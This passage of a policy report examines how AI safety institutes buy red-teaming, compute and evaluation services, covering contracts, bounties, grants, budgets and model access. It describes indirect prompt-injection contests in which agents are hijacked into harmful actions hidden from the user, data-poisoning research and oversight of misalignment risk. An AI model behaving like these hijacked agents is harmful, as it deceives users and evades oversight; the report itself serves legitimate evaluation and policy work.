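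The resulting list of weaknesses can also go out of date quickly. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tried the same 2,679 attacks, all of which had succeeded at least once before, on two Google models. The attacks worked 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. A determined attacker would write new attacks for the newer model, so the drop may overstate how much safer it is.

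Good attackers are scarce, too. The same study found five families of attacks that worked, with small changes, across several models and scenarios, and four of them each came from a single person. An institute may need someone that skilled within days of a new model's release.

### A retained team

On January 30, 2024, DSIT awarded Turing Innovations a contract for "Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts" without competition, and work began ten days later. The contract was worth £107,166.82 (DSIT, 2024). This was below the £139,688 threshold at which the full procurement rules applied to central government services, according to the UK government's *Procurement Policy Note 11/23*, so the department announced the award only on Contracts Finder, a website that also lists smaller contracts.

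The department then extended the contract and raised its value to £160,750.23. It updated the first notice on April 9 and published another the next day on Find a Tender, the site for larger contracts. The second notice, DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024), explains that a "contract variation" had taken the value over the threshold. It dates the contract to March 12, which may be when the two sides agreed to the change. The work was due to end on May 21.

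The increase was exactly 50 percent. Under *The Public Contracts Regulations 2015* (2015), a department could add necessary services to a contract without a new competition if changing suppliers was impractical and the price rose by no more than half. The rule may not strictly have covered a contract that began below the threshold, and the notices don't mention it. But the department raised two other contracts for the institute by the same proportion that spring, as DSIT (2024) and DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024) record:

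| Work | First value | Raised to |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming with human experts (Turing Innovations) | £107,166.82 | £160,750.23 |
| Cyber evaluation and safeguards (Pattern Labs) | £195,434 | £293,151 |
| Analysis and research for safety programs | $334,523.01 | $501,784.52 |

Three increases of exactly half suggest that officials calculated how much they could add rather than what the remaining work would cost. The extra time may still have been worthwhile, since a team that is finding weaknesses can usually find more, and a new competition would probably have interrupted the work. But the public can't tell what the additional £53,583.41 for Turing Innovations paid for, because the notice describes the work only by repeating its title.

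DSIT said that only Turing Innovations could do the work, for technical reasons it did not explain. It could have made the same argument for a larger contract, so the low starting value probably didn't decide whether there was a competition. DSIT would have done better to include a priced option to extend in the original contract, which the regulations also allowed.

In 2024, UK AISI sought a team to attack leading models and develop defenses. Bids closed on June 6, and Pattern Labs started 103 days later, on September 17. DSIT's *AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards* (2024) gives the contract's value as £459,875 and its term as six months, with an option for three more. According to PublicTechnology, the contract set aside the first month for agreeing on the scope with the institute's researchers. After that, the firm would deliver attacks, defenses and data continuously and meet a researcher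 every week.

This arrangement suits red-teaming because the institute can redirect the team whenever a new model or a surprising result appears. The institute pays for the team's time even if the team finds little, but it also gets the team's judgment about which weaknesses matter. The competition took longer than Pattern Labs' direct award in January, when work began 17 days after the decision, but it may have saved money. The direct award cost about £100,000 a month after its extension, while the later contract cost between £51,000 and £77,000 a month, depending on whether the price included the optional months. The jobs differed, so this is only weak evidence that competition lowered the price.

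### A public contest

Gray Swan, an American AI security company, runs public contests in which people attack AI models for prize money. DSIT (2024) lists a £440,000 contract between UK AISI and Gray Swan for building tests.

For one contest, Gray Swan and its partners wrote 41 scenarios in which an AI agent did a routine job, such as sorting email or fixing a program, while participants tried to hijack it through the material it read. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that participants found at least one successful attack on every model.

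The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably succeed less often, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and Gray Swan had asked developers to turn off additional filters. But successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so there was no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find.

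UK AISI and several AI companies sponsored the contest, which had a prize pool of $40,000. That is about $4.60 per successful attack, excluding the cost of Gray Swan's staff and of running the models. Gray Swan's account does not break down the prize money by sponsor, so it's unclear how much the British government paid. CAISI helped plan the analysis and commented on the scoring, but the paper does not name it as a sponsor.

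The first round took place in the last quarter of 2025, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan released the results in the week of March 18, 2026, as Dziemian announced in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026). Gray Swan therefore published them about three to five and a half months after launch, and most of that time was spent on analysis after the attacks had stopped. The sponsors may have seen results earlier. An earlier Gray Swan contest, which opened in March 2025, took about as long. The paper on it, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), appeared that July.

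Gray Swan has since held more rounds, in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Regular rounds could help governments more than faster analysis, because an institute could ask to include a new model in the next round without arranging a separate purchase. A public contest is still a poor way to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, since a successful attack would give a stranger dangerous information.

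The companies also helped design the test, and Anthropic proposed the contest. Anthropic's models did best, but this isn't evidence of bias, since Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants and showed the models in a different order to each person. Still, a regulator that wanted to use such a ranking against a company would need more control over the design than UK AISI and CAISI had.

The two governments mainly got data from the contest. Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download, but it shared the full set with UK AISI and CAISI. The two agencies can therefore compare how different companies' models fail, which no single company can do from its share. UK AISI also used the 2025 contest to recruit, offering fast-tracked job interviews to the ten most successful participants.

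### Paying for quantity or severity

The 2025 contest's prizes came to $171,800, sponsored by UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how participants could win it:

| What the prize rewarded | Amount |
|---|---|
| The most successful attacks | $86,000 |
| A share for each successful attack | $45,000 |
| Being first to reach every goal on a model | $25,800 |
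| Finding harmless requests that models refused | $10,000 |
| A newcomer's first success | $5,000 |

About three-quarters of the money depended on the number of successes, and none depended on how much harm an attack could do. Participants could count only one success for each goal on each model, which prevented the simplest way to pad the count. But they could be paid again for using the same idea on another model or for another goal.

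One participant in the later contest produced 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A flat fee per success could have paid that person dozens of times for a single idea. The idea was still among the contest's most valuable results, because it revealed a weakness that many models share, so one flat fee might have been too little for discovering it.

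A flat fee also encourages people to attack weak models. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to hijack, and re-ran them on the other models, where they worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time. None of the re-run attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B, a much easier target, worked on Opus. A successful attack on the hardest model was therefore far more informative, but a flat fee would pay the same for an attack on either model.

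A government that wants to compare 13 models needs many attempts on each, and small prizes are a cheap way to get them. Such prizes are less suited to finding the one weakness that could cause a disaster. The US government had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shut off days after its launch because of one alleged way around its safeguards against hacking, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

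A bounty can pay more for a dangerous finding than for a trivial one. OpenAI's safety bounty covers problems "leading to material harm," according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. But someone has to judge how severe a finding is, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that OpenAI and Anthropic do this themselves for their bounties on weapons-related risks, using criteria that researchers can't see. A company that advertises how well its model withstands attack has a reason to understate a finding's severity.

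These bounties also come with nondisclosure agreements that stop researchers from telling a government what they found, so governments can't rely on them to stay informed. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and would benefit from more demand for outside testing, but he and Barton-Cooper quote the companies' own secrecy terms.

If an institute offered its own bounties, it could publish its severity scale and let outside experts hear appeals. It would also need staff to check each report and pass it to the developer. According to Professional Security, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI warn that organizations without proper procedures might mishandle the reports. UK AISI drew on its experience judging the 2025 contest.

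The cost could be hard to predict. The 2025 contest controlled part of it by splitting fixed pools of $15,000 among all successes, so 3,000 successes in one pool would earn $5 each. But each success pays less when more people succeed, which is a poor incentive for someone considering weeks of difficult work.

Serious weaknesses are taking longer to find. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that it could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that its experts needed much longer to find a method that worked generally (UKTN, *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds*, 2025). A bounty pays only for weaknesses found, so a researcher could spend the extra time and earn nothing. Unless an institute offered large bounties, the best researchers would probably prefer a salary or a retainer.

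### Research grants

UK AISI opened its Challenge Fund on March 5, 2025, with £5 million for research on AI security. That is more than five times the combined value of the Turing Innovations and Pattern Labs contracts above. AISI's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project for researchers at universities and nonprofits, so firms like Pattern Labs don't appear to qualify. The fund's subjects include how attackers get around safeguards and how to stop them.

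Applicants first submit a short proposal, which the institute reviews within two to four weeks. Those who pass spend about two weeks developing a full application with one of the institute's researchers, and the institute decides within another four weeks. The whole process should take 8 to 10 weeks, plus the time to sign an agreement. That is faster than the competition Pattern Labs won, but the research starts only afterward.

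In *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the UK government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks, or by late May. The institute was still inviting applicants to a webinar on June 12, and a later notice, DSIT (2025), set an application deadline of August 1. The notice lists April 1, 2026, as both the start and end of the work, so the date is probably a placeholder. If the start date is real, researchers who applied at the deadline had to wait eight months to begin.

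A grant is a reasonable way to pay for a new method of attack or defense, especially because the fund wants projects that would not happen without its money. But it's a poor way to get a particular model tested by a particular date, because researchers choose the question and the institute can't easily redirect them when a worrying model comes out. The fund keeps some control by paying monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. That protects public money if a project stalls, but a small nonprofit has to cover its staff and computing costs until the payment arrives, unless it persuades the institute to make an exception and pay in advance.

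## How safety institutes obtain compute

Safety institutes need compute to use companies' models through the companies' own services, to run downloadable models on machines the institutes control, and to train or modify models for research. Governments can already buy most of this compute quickly as a standard product, so a more flexible contract would save little time. Compute is harder to get when the work is secret, or when an institute doesn't want to depend on the companies whose models it tests.

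### Three needs and what they cost

The simplest option for an institute is to use a model through its developer's service, paying for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads or writes. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra this way, in runs that cost $26,098 and $48,090. The institute needs no hardware, but the developer controls which version of the model answers and may keep the test questions unless the terms forbid it.

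The U.S. Treasury has explored buying tokens directly from leading AI companies instead of making a one-time purchase of particular tools. A similar contract could let a safety institute switch to a company's newest model without a new purchase. But the Treasury wants the models for its own work, while an institute would also need permission to ask them dangerous questions.

The second job is running open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Memory is often the first constraint. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has 2.3 terabytes of chip memory, according to Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer SYS-822GS-NB3RT*. A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight, or two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Either version would fit on one server, but the larger one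 would leave little memory for long conversations. NIST paid $2,189,867 for four servers of this type in August 2026 (HigherGov, 2026), or about $547,000 each.

Training takes much more hardware. A common method of retraining every weight needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, so the same model would fill about seven of these servers, not counting working space. Methods that change only a small part of a model need less hardware and may be enough to find out what it can do without its safeguards.

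UK AISI has done research of this third kind on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The university's *UK Sovereign AI* mentions UK AISI's study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful material in the text a model learns from, so researchers usually have to train models to study it.

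Testing AI agents can make the first two jobs much more expensive, because an agent often rereads its whole history before each action. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. That is 55,000 tokens for a 10-step task and 5.05 million for a 100-step task, so a task ten times as long takes about 92 times as much reading. Real bills usually rise less steeply, since many services charge less for text the model has already processed and some agents condense their history.

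Testers also have to repeat each task, because an agent can fail it once and succeed the next time. Running 200 tasks ten times each with three software setups takes 6,000 runs. The cost is hard to budget for, and a lower reasoning setting may not reduce it, as GPT-6 Astra's runs showed.

### Britain's national supercomputers

The British government has promised UK AISI its own share of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of publicly funded supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI, but has not said publicly how large that share is. *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), a slide deck from April of that year, already listed the institute as having a share of Isambard. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) then guaranteed the institute a "dedicated track" and let it decide how to use its capacity. The trade association techUK welcomed the roadmap but wanted more detail on how the government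 would divide the compute.

Even a small share of Isambard-AI would be valuable. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, so 1 percent is about 54 chips, or roughly 119,000 chip-hours over three months. Under the ordinary access rules in DSIT's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2025), a first-time research project could get up to 10,000 hours over the same period, and a small company up to 20,000. With its own track, the institute also doesn't have to apply for each project. DSIT conceded that the allocation of public compute had too often been slow and fragmented.

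Isambard-AI took a long time to arrive. The government set aside £100 million for the AI Research Resource (AIRR) in its spring 2023 budget and raised that to £300 million in November, on the first day of its AI Safety Summit, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder. The grant terms, in University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, listed AI safety research among the machine's purposes and called for a small first phase by the end of March 2024 and the full machine by September 30.

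The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that Isambard-AI was still under construction in July 2024 and became operational in July 2025. The launch came about 20 months after the summit announcement and more than nine months after the planned date. By then, some researchers had been using many of the AIRR's new chips for six months under an early access scheme.

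Isambard-AI ranked as the 11th most powerful supercomputer in the world in November 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. But a government has to choose most of a supercomputer's hardware at the start. The university planned to run Isambard-AI for five years, and Narayan reported in April 2026 that its number of chips had not changed since launch. It will probably remain useful for research on small and medium-sized models long after it stops being well suited to running the largest ones.

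DSIT planned for this by combining its own supercomputers with rented cloud computing. The supercomputers would mainly train models, while the cloud would handle sudden increases in demand and much of the work of running finished models. The government added a call for cloud access to its *AI Research Resource* (2026) page on July 17, 2026, exactly a year after the roadmap. By then it had also expanded the AIRR, and UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers researchers time on Zenith, a newer machine.

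### The American hosting notice

The US center looked for a commercial supplier instead. On February 24, 2026, NIST published *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (NIST, 2026), a market research notice for firms that could run open-weight models (inference) for the center. NIST was the buyer and the center was the intended user, as MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* also reported.

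NIST wanted each new model running within a few business days of its release. The supplier would have to keep none of the data, charge a price in line with the rest of the industry, and add capacity quickly without making NIST reserve it all in advance. These terms suit an institute whose workload jumps whenever a major model comes out. But the supplier has to pay for spare chips even while they sit idle, so it may refuse to offer an ordinary price or run short on the busiest days.

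NIST also asked for a checklist to confirm that the supplier was running each model correctly. If the supplier sets up a model's reasoning or use of software tools incorrectly, the model may score badly on a hacking test, and officials could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

On March 10, the day replies were due, NIST published a revised notice and gave firms six more days. In the revision, *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (NIST, 2026), it added three main requirements:

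- The center must be able to send a model raw text, without the formatting that normally marks a chat between a user and an assistant. Testers can use this to look for behavior that the chat format hides.
- The center must be able to use the chips directly, for any work it chooses. It could then modify models as well as run them.
- The supplier must protect sensitive government information, use strong login and encryption methods, and keep all equipment and data in the United States.

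The new requirements made the service more useful but probably reduced the number of possible suppliers. Some companies may sell access to models by the token without renting out the underlying machines, while others may rent out machines but be unable to set up new models within days. NIST could have split the work into two purchases, much as the EU AI Office bought its testing software separately from its tests.

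NIST expected to request quotations by the end of March and sign a contract by the end of June. It does not appear to have published a request or an award. It may have abandoned the purchase, or it may have placed an order under an existing contract, which would be harder to trace. The second is possible because NIST had asked firms which existing contracts they held.

The four servers that NIST bought in August could do some of the same work, but public records don't show which part of the agency will use them. Nine firms bid for the order, which NIST placed through a NASA-run contract that agencies across the government use to buy computer equipment. The order was due to finish on October 29, about two months after NIST placed it.

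American institutes may also be able to use public research facilities. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation launched a center to help researchers get computing power and other resources, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026). It is unclear whether CAISSI would qualify. A shared facility would suit CAISSI's longer research projects better than urgent tests, unless CAISSI had a guaranteed share like UK AISI's.

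### Buying chips or renting them

NIST's August order gives a real price for a comparison between owning chips and renting them. Four servers with eight chips each cost $2,189,867, or about $68,400 per chip. The other figures here are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- The chips are useful for three years and then worth nothing.
- Power, space, repairs and staff cost 20 percent of the purchase price each year, however much the institute uses the chips.
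- A similar chip rents for $6 an hour, and the institute pays only for the hours it uses.

Owning the servers would cost about $3.5 million over three years. In that time the 32 chips could supply 840,960 chip-hours, at $4.17 each if they were never idle. Renting at $6 would cost the same as owning if the institute used the chips 69 percent of the time. Below that, renting would be cheaper. The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions:

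| Rental price per chip-hour | Break-even use, three-year life | Break-even use, two-year life |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | Renting always cheaper | Renting always cheaper |
| $6 | 69% | 91% |
| $8 | 52% | 68% |

Falling prices also favor renting. If the $6 rental price fell by a quarter each year, the institute would have to use its chips about 90 percent of the time over three years to break even on buying them.

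An institute that only tests new models would probably use chips too little for owning them to save money. If it used 32 chips for one week in every four, renting would cost about $1.3 million over three years, compared with $3.5 million for owning. Renting can also be faster. If the institute can split up a job that takes 32 chips four weeks, it could rent 128 chips and finish in one week, for about $129,000 either way. During a 30-day review before a model's release, saving three weeks could matter far more than any saving on hardware.

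Owning chips makes more sense than renting them for an institute with a steady research program, because its researchers can use the chips between urgent tests. Owning also helps when rented chips are scarce. An institute that rents by the hour may find none available the week a major model comes out, when many others want to try it.

An institute can also reserve capacity by paying a cloud company to hold a certain number of chips for it. The hourly price is usually lower, but the institute pays even when the chips are idle. It might be sensible to own or reserve enough chips for everyday research and rent the rest by the hour. Renting extra chips only works if the institute has signed the rental agreement and passed the security checks before it needs them.

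### Why prototype agreements fit compute poorly

A prototype OTA is useful when nobody has built what the government needs. But many suppliers sell chips and servers, and a buyer can describe them precisely. The U.S. Probation & Pretrial Services Office's *Request for Quotation* (2026), for example, sought the lowest-priced server that met its technical needs and could run AI models for 45 to 65 people at once.

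Ordinary purchases can be fast. In May 2026, NIST asked small businesses for a computer with one of two powerful Nvidia chips to support research on 3D printing. It gave them 15 days to reply and wanted delivery within 30 days of the award (*Computer for Modeling, Simulation, and Artificial Intelligence in Additive Manufacturing*, 2026). Negotiating an OTA from scratch could easily take longer than that.

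A follow-on award would also be of little use, because a new competition for servers can take two weeks and may bring offers of newer chips at a lower price. NIST let bidders on the 3D-printing computer offer either Nvidia's H200 chip or its newer B300, but it had specified Windows and had to tell bidders that they could propose a different operating system for the B300. A government committed to one supplier's hardware for several years would have more trouble adjusting.

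NIST's own other transaction authority (OTA) doesn't require a prototype, so the center could legally use it to rent compute. But it would give up the bids and standard clauses of an ordinary purchase and get little in return. The case for using OTA to buy the hosting service is slightly stronger, because quality varies between suppliers. But NIST could address that in a standard contract by having each bidder run a model whose correct results are known and rejecting any bidder whose results are too far off.

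An OTA would be more useful for compute that doesn't exist yet. An institute might want a system that lets it test a developer's model without seeing the secret weights, and without the developer seeing the test questions. Several firms might have to try different designs, and the institute would have good reason to pay for prototypes.

### Credits from AI companies

Companies sometimes give compute away. In July 2026, Google's public sector business announced that it would contribute $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI research program. In *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026), Nilanjan Sengupta of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks praised the program's approach to working with companies and called their contributions an investment, after which "the revenue will flow."

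That may be a fair bargain for a physics laboratory, but it is much worse for a safety institute. If Google supplied a large part of an institute's compute, the institute would have a reason to avoid upsetting Google, even if nobody at the company mentioned the credits. Google could also let the credits run out after a critical report without giving a reason. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a favorable result was independent.

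Free access to the model under test is less of a problem than free general cloud credits. An institute could buy the same computing elsewhere, but it often can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access. Paying for that access would do little to make the test more independent. It matters more that the developer can't cut off access when the results look bad.

An institute that accepts credits could reduce the conflict of interest by fixing the amount before testing starts, publishing it, and spending the credits only on research unrelated to the donor's models. Paying for cloud computing doesn't entirely remove the problem, because some of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models. An institute testing Gemini on Google's cloud would still depend on Google to run the machines and keep its test questions private. Using another company's cloud would be safer for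 any test that doesn't require Google's.

UK AISI worked closely with Anthropic, whose models it tests, on a poisoning study. The study used a public supercomputer, so the institute didn't rely on Anthropic for compute. People could still question the collaboration itself.

### Classified compute

Some tests of weapons-related abilities need classified questions or answers, and an institute can't run those on an ordinary rented server. The building, the network and the people who maintain the machines all need security approval. The hosting service that NIST described would have handled sensitive but not classified information.

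Mahmood reports that shortages of classified compute delay or end AI projects in the US government, and he wants Congress to order a rapid expansion of secure capacity. He is writing about agencies that want to use AI, but a safety institute would compete with them for the same machines. The Pentagon is adding to that demand. Around the start of May 2026, it issued contracts to companies including Nvidia and SpaceX for AI products on networks that can store classified information, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

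The case for owning or reserving chips is therefore stronger for classified work than in the buy-or-rent example. An institute can't count on renting another hundred approved chips for a week, so it may have to pay for chips that sit idle until they are needed. CAISSI could reduce that cost by sharing machines with a defense agency or a national laboratory, provided they agreed whose work would come first when a new model arrived.

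Running a company's closed model on such a system also requires the company to hand over a copy or set one up there. An institute could then ask classified questions without the developer seeing them, if its arrangement were similar to the military's with Anthropic. In the dispute over Claude, a court found that Anthropic could not access the military's copies of the model. But such an arrangement takes time to build, and Anthropic's facility clearance alone took 18 months.

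## Budgets, staff and access to models as limits on oversight

NIST has been able to sign OTAs since 2022, and most of the compute that testers need is an ordinary commercial product, so a lack of legal flexibility can't be the main thing holding CAISI back. Writers who play down contracting blame shortages of money, staff and access to models, and they are mostly right about the American center. Their argument is weaker for Britain, which spends far more on its institute, and for the EU, which can order companies to cooperate.

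### What the American center can afford

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts the center's resources at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology modernization fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. IFP also estimates the cost of two larger versions of the center. The minimal version could test new models for the most serious risks and write basic standards. The full version could test more often and more broadly, and help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects.

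| Budget | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Center's appropriation, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| Appropriation plus half the loan | About $15 million |
| House bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| IFP's minimal center | $26 million |
| White House request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| UK AISI | About $80 million |
| IFP's full center | $84 million |

The British figure is approximate. It comes from an Associated Press story, carried by ABC News in November, that put the American center's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP also calculates that the American center would get $850 million a year if it received the same share of government spending as Britain's does. That comparison is much less useful, because testing a model doesn't cost a larger government more.

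IFP based its estimates on conversations with people at leading evaluation organizations and on staffing at similar bodies. It assumed each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other expenses, and acknowledged that this is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for compute or contracts.

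Contracts and grants are a small share of the budget IFP proposes, but they come to about $7 million a year for the full center and $2 million for the minimal one. NIST's agreements for chemical and biological tests allow an average of $600,000 a year. With the budget IFP wants, the center would probably buy much more from outsiders than it does now, so slow contracting would affect it more.

The White House's $27 million request would pay for 34 new AI positions, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a committee member who sponsored the $20 million bill, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, Roll Call reported. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. In July he told the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that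 the right figure was probably close to $100 million. Kratsios agreed that the center could use more money but did not name an amount.

Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, but Congress has not settled funding levels (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its funding bills on November 12. A temporary funding law runs until December 11, and such laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's level and stop them from starting new projects. For CAISSI, that level is $10 million without the loan, so it may now have a third less to spend than in fiscal 2026. An OTA can't help, because an official can't commit money that Congress hasn't provided.

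The administration could move money to the center from elsewhere in NIST. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can redirect about 70 percent of its main research account. But the White House has asked Congress to cut that account from $1.25 billion to $729 million. Most of the cut would come from ending one-time projects that Congress had chosen, but about $115 million would come from the rest of the account, and NIST's other laboratories would be reluctant to give up more.

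### Why flexible buying needs experts

On September 30, 2026, NIST marked all six teams it listed at the center as not hiring. One team also takes researchers through a National Academies fellowship, which has two application rounds a year. The center may have no money for new staff. If so, a bigger budget would let it hire again, but it would still have to compete with AI companies on pay. Kratsios wants experts to come for limited "tours of duty." The House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the center may hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the cap.

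The center also lacks a permanent director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then. A supplier can't make up for this, because someone in the government has to decide which risk to pay to test for first.

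The shortage of technical experts that GAO found at all five agencies continued after they signed contracts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example, had trouble getting the data scientists and security experts it needed to check that a vendor's system was detecting threats. Officials said this delayed their work on the purchase.

A buyer without experts can make mistakes at every step of a flexible purchase. Suppose an institute asks firms how they would measure a model's hacking ability. One offers 1,000 quiz questions for $200,000, and another offers 30 exercises in which the model has to break into a practice network, for $600,000. The exercises are the better test, because a model can know a lot about hacking without being able to carry out an attack. An official who doesn't know this could choose the quiz because it costs less and has more questions. That could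 happen under a standard contract too, but an OTA has fewer published criteria and gives rivals fewer chances to object, so the mistake is more likely to go unnoticed.

The official then has to negotiate the terms. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a tool that uses AI to assess damage after disasters, then found that they couldn't share its results with other federal and state agencies because they hadn't obtained the rights at the start. Officials are more likely to miss a term like this when they write an agreement from scratch. An official who didn't know how much a model's score can depend on the software setup also wouldn't think to specify the setup.

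Finally, someone has to judge the vendor's work. Officials who run some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample thought the quality of a vendor's service mattered more than the quality of its algorithms. Service quality is hard to write into a specification, and people who have done similar work can judge it more easily. For example, UK AISI's weekly meetings with Pattern Labs were useful because the institute's researcher could understand the results and redirect the team.

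### What developers let evaluators see

On May 5, 2026, the American center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government test their models before and after release, including on classified systems. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testing these versions can reveal whether a model is able to answer questions about weapons that it would refuse with its usual safeguards in place.

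Forty evaluations is a lot for such a small center. NIST does not say how many used outside suppliers, but its first recorded order for chemical and biological tests took effect only in October 2025, so the center's own staff probably did most of the work. This supports the view that a government team with access to models can do a good deal even if it cannot sign contracts quickly. The quality of the evaluations is harder to judge because the center has since stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

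The agreements are voluntary, and the executive order of June 2026 kept them that way. In September, President Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Six developers are part of the pact, and the White House created a Super Intelligence Force to carry it out (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The force has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Under the plan, the director of national intelligence may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. If that body also ran the tests, companies would have less reason to share models with CAISSI, however quickly it could hire evaluators.

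Outside evaluators may also struggle to get access to models. NIST said that evaluators from across the government may take part in tests under the May agreements, but it did not mention contractors. A developer that trusts a government laboratory with an unreleased model may not trust a firm that also works for its competitors. An institute should therefore agree with developers on which outside evaluators may take part before it hires any.

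Evaluators also need more than access to a model. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, published a review of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

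Examples missing from the public version of the report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples do not seem to have changed METR's view that the risk was low, but they affected its reasons. Good monitoring may keep the risk low when a more capable model arrives, but if the risk is low because today's models are limited, the next model could raise it. An evaluator who had read only the public report could have reached the same conclusion about the current risk and been too confident about the future.

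Evaluators hired by a government can get this kind of material only if the developer agrees to share it or the law requires the developer to do so. The EU AI Office has had its full powers to demand access since August 2026, so the evaluators it hires are in a stronger position than those hired by CAISI or UK AISI.

### Testing without sharing secrets

Developers don't want to share model weights with evaluators, who in turn want to keep their held-out questions private. In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for organizations to compute together without pooling their data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research on tests in which the model, the data or the questions have to stay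 confidential.

OpenMined's main software, PySyft, was built for studying data that its owner won't release. A researcher sends the owner code for an analysis. The owner checks the code, runs it on the private data and returns only the approved result. In an AI evaluation, the developer could run the institute's test in much the same way and send back the scores. Also hiding the questions from the developer is harder, and may require encryption, a neutral third party, or hardware that keeps both sides from seeing the data it processes.

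If this method works, it could also make contracting easier. A developer would have less reason to object to a contractor who never holds the model, and a small evaluator could work for an institute without building its own secure facilities. But evaluators often need to read a model's reasoning to find out why it failed, and METR learned about Anthropic's monitoring from specific examples. A system that releases only a score would hide that kind of evidence. The developer also has to agree to take part.

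The center can't pay a partner under a CRADA, so OpenMined has to find money elsewhere for its share of the research, which could slow the project.

### Evaluators who also work for AI companies

Several organizations that governments have hired, including FAR.AI and Gray Swan, also work with the companies whose models they may have to judge. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a published account of the model's safety tests, Anthropic credited SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science with helping to develop virology tasks. All three are among NIST's five suppliers of chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes hacking tests by Pattern Labs, which UK AISI had hired in 2024. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in June 2025, while Scale was building DualChem with the American center.

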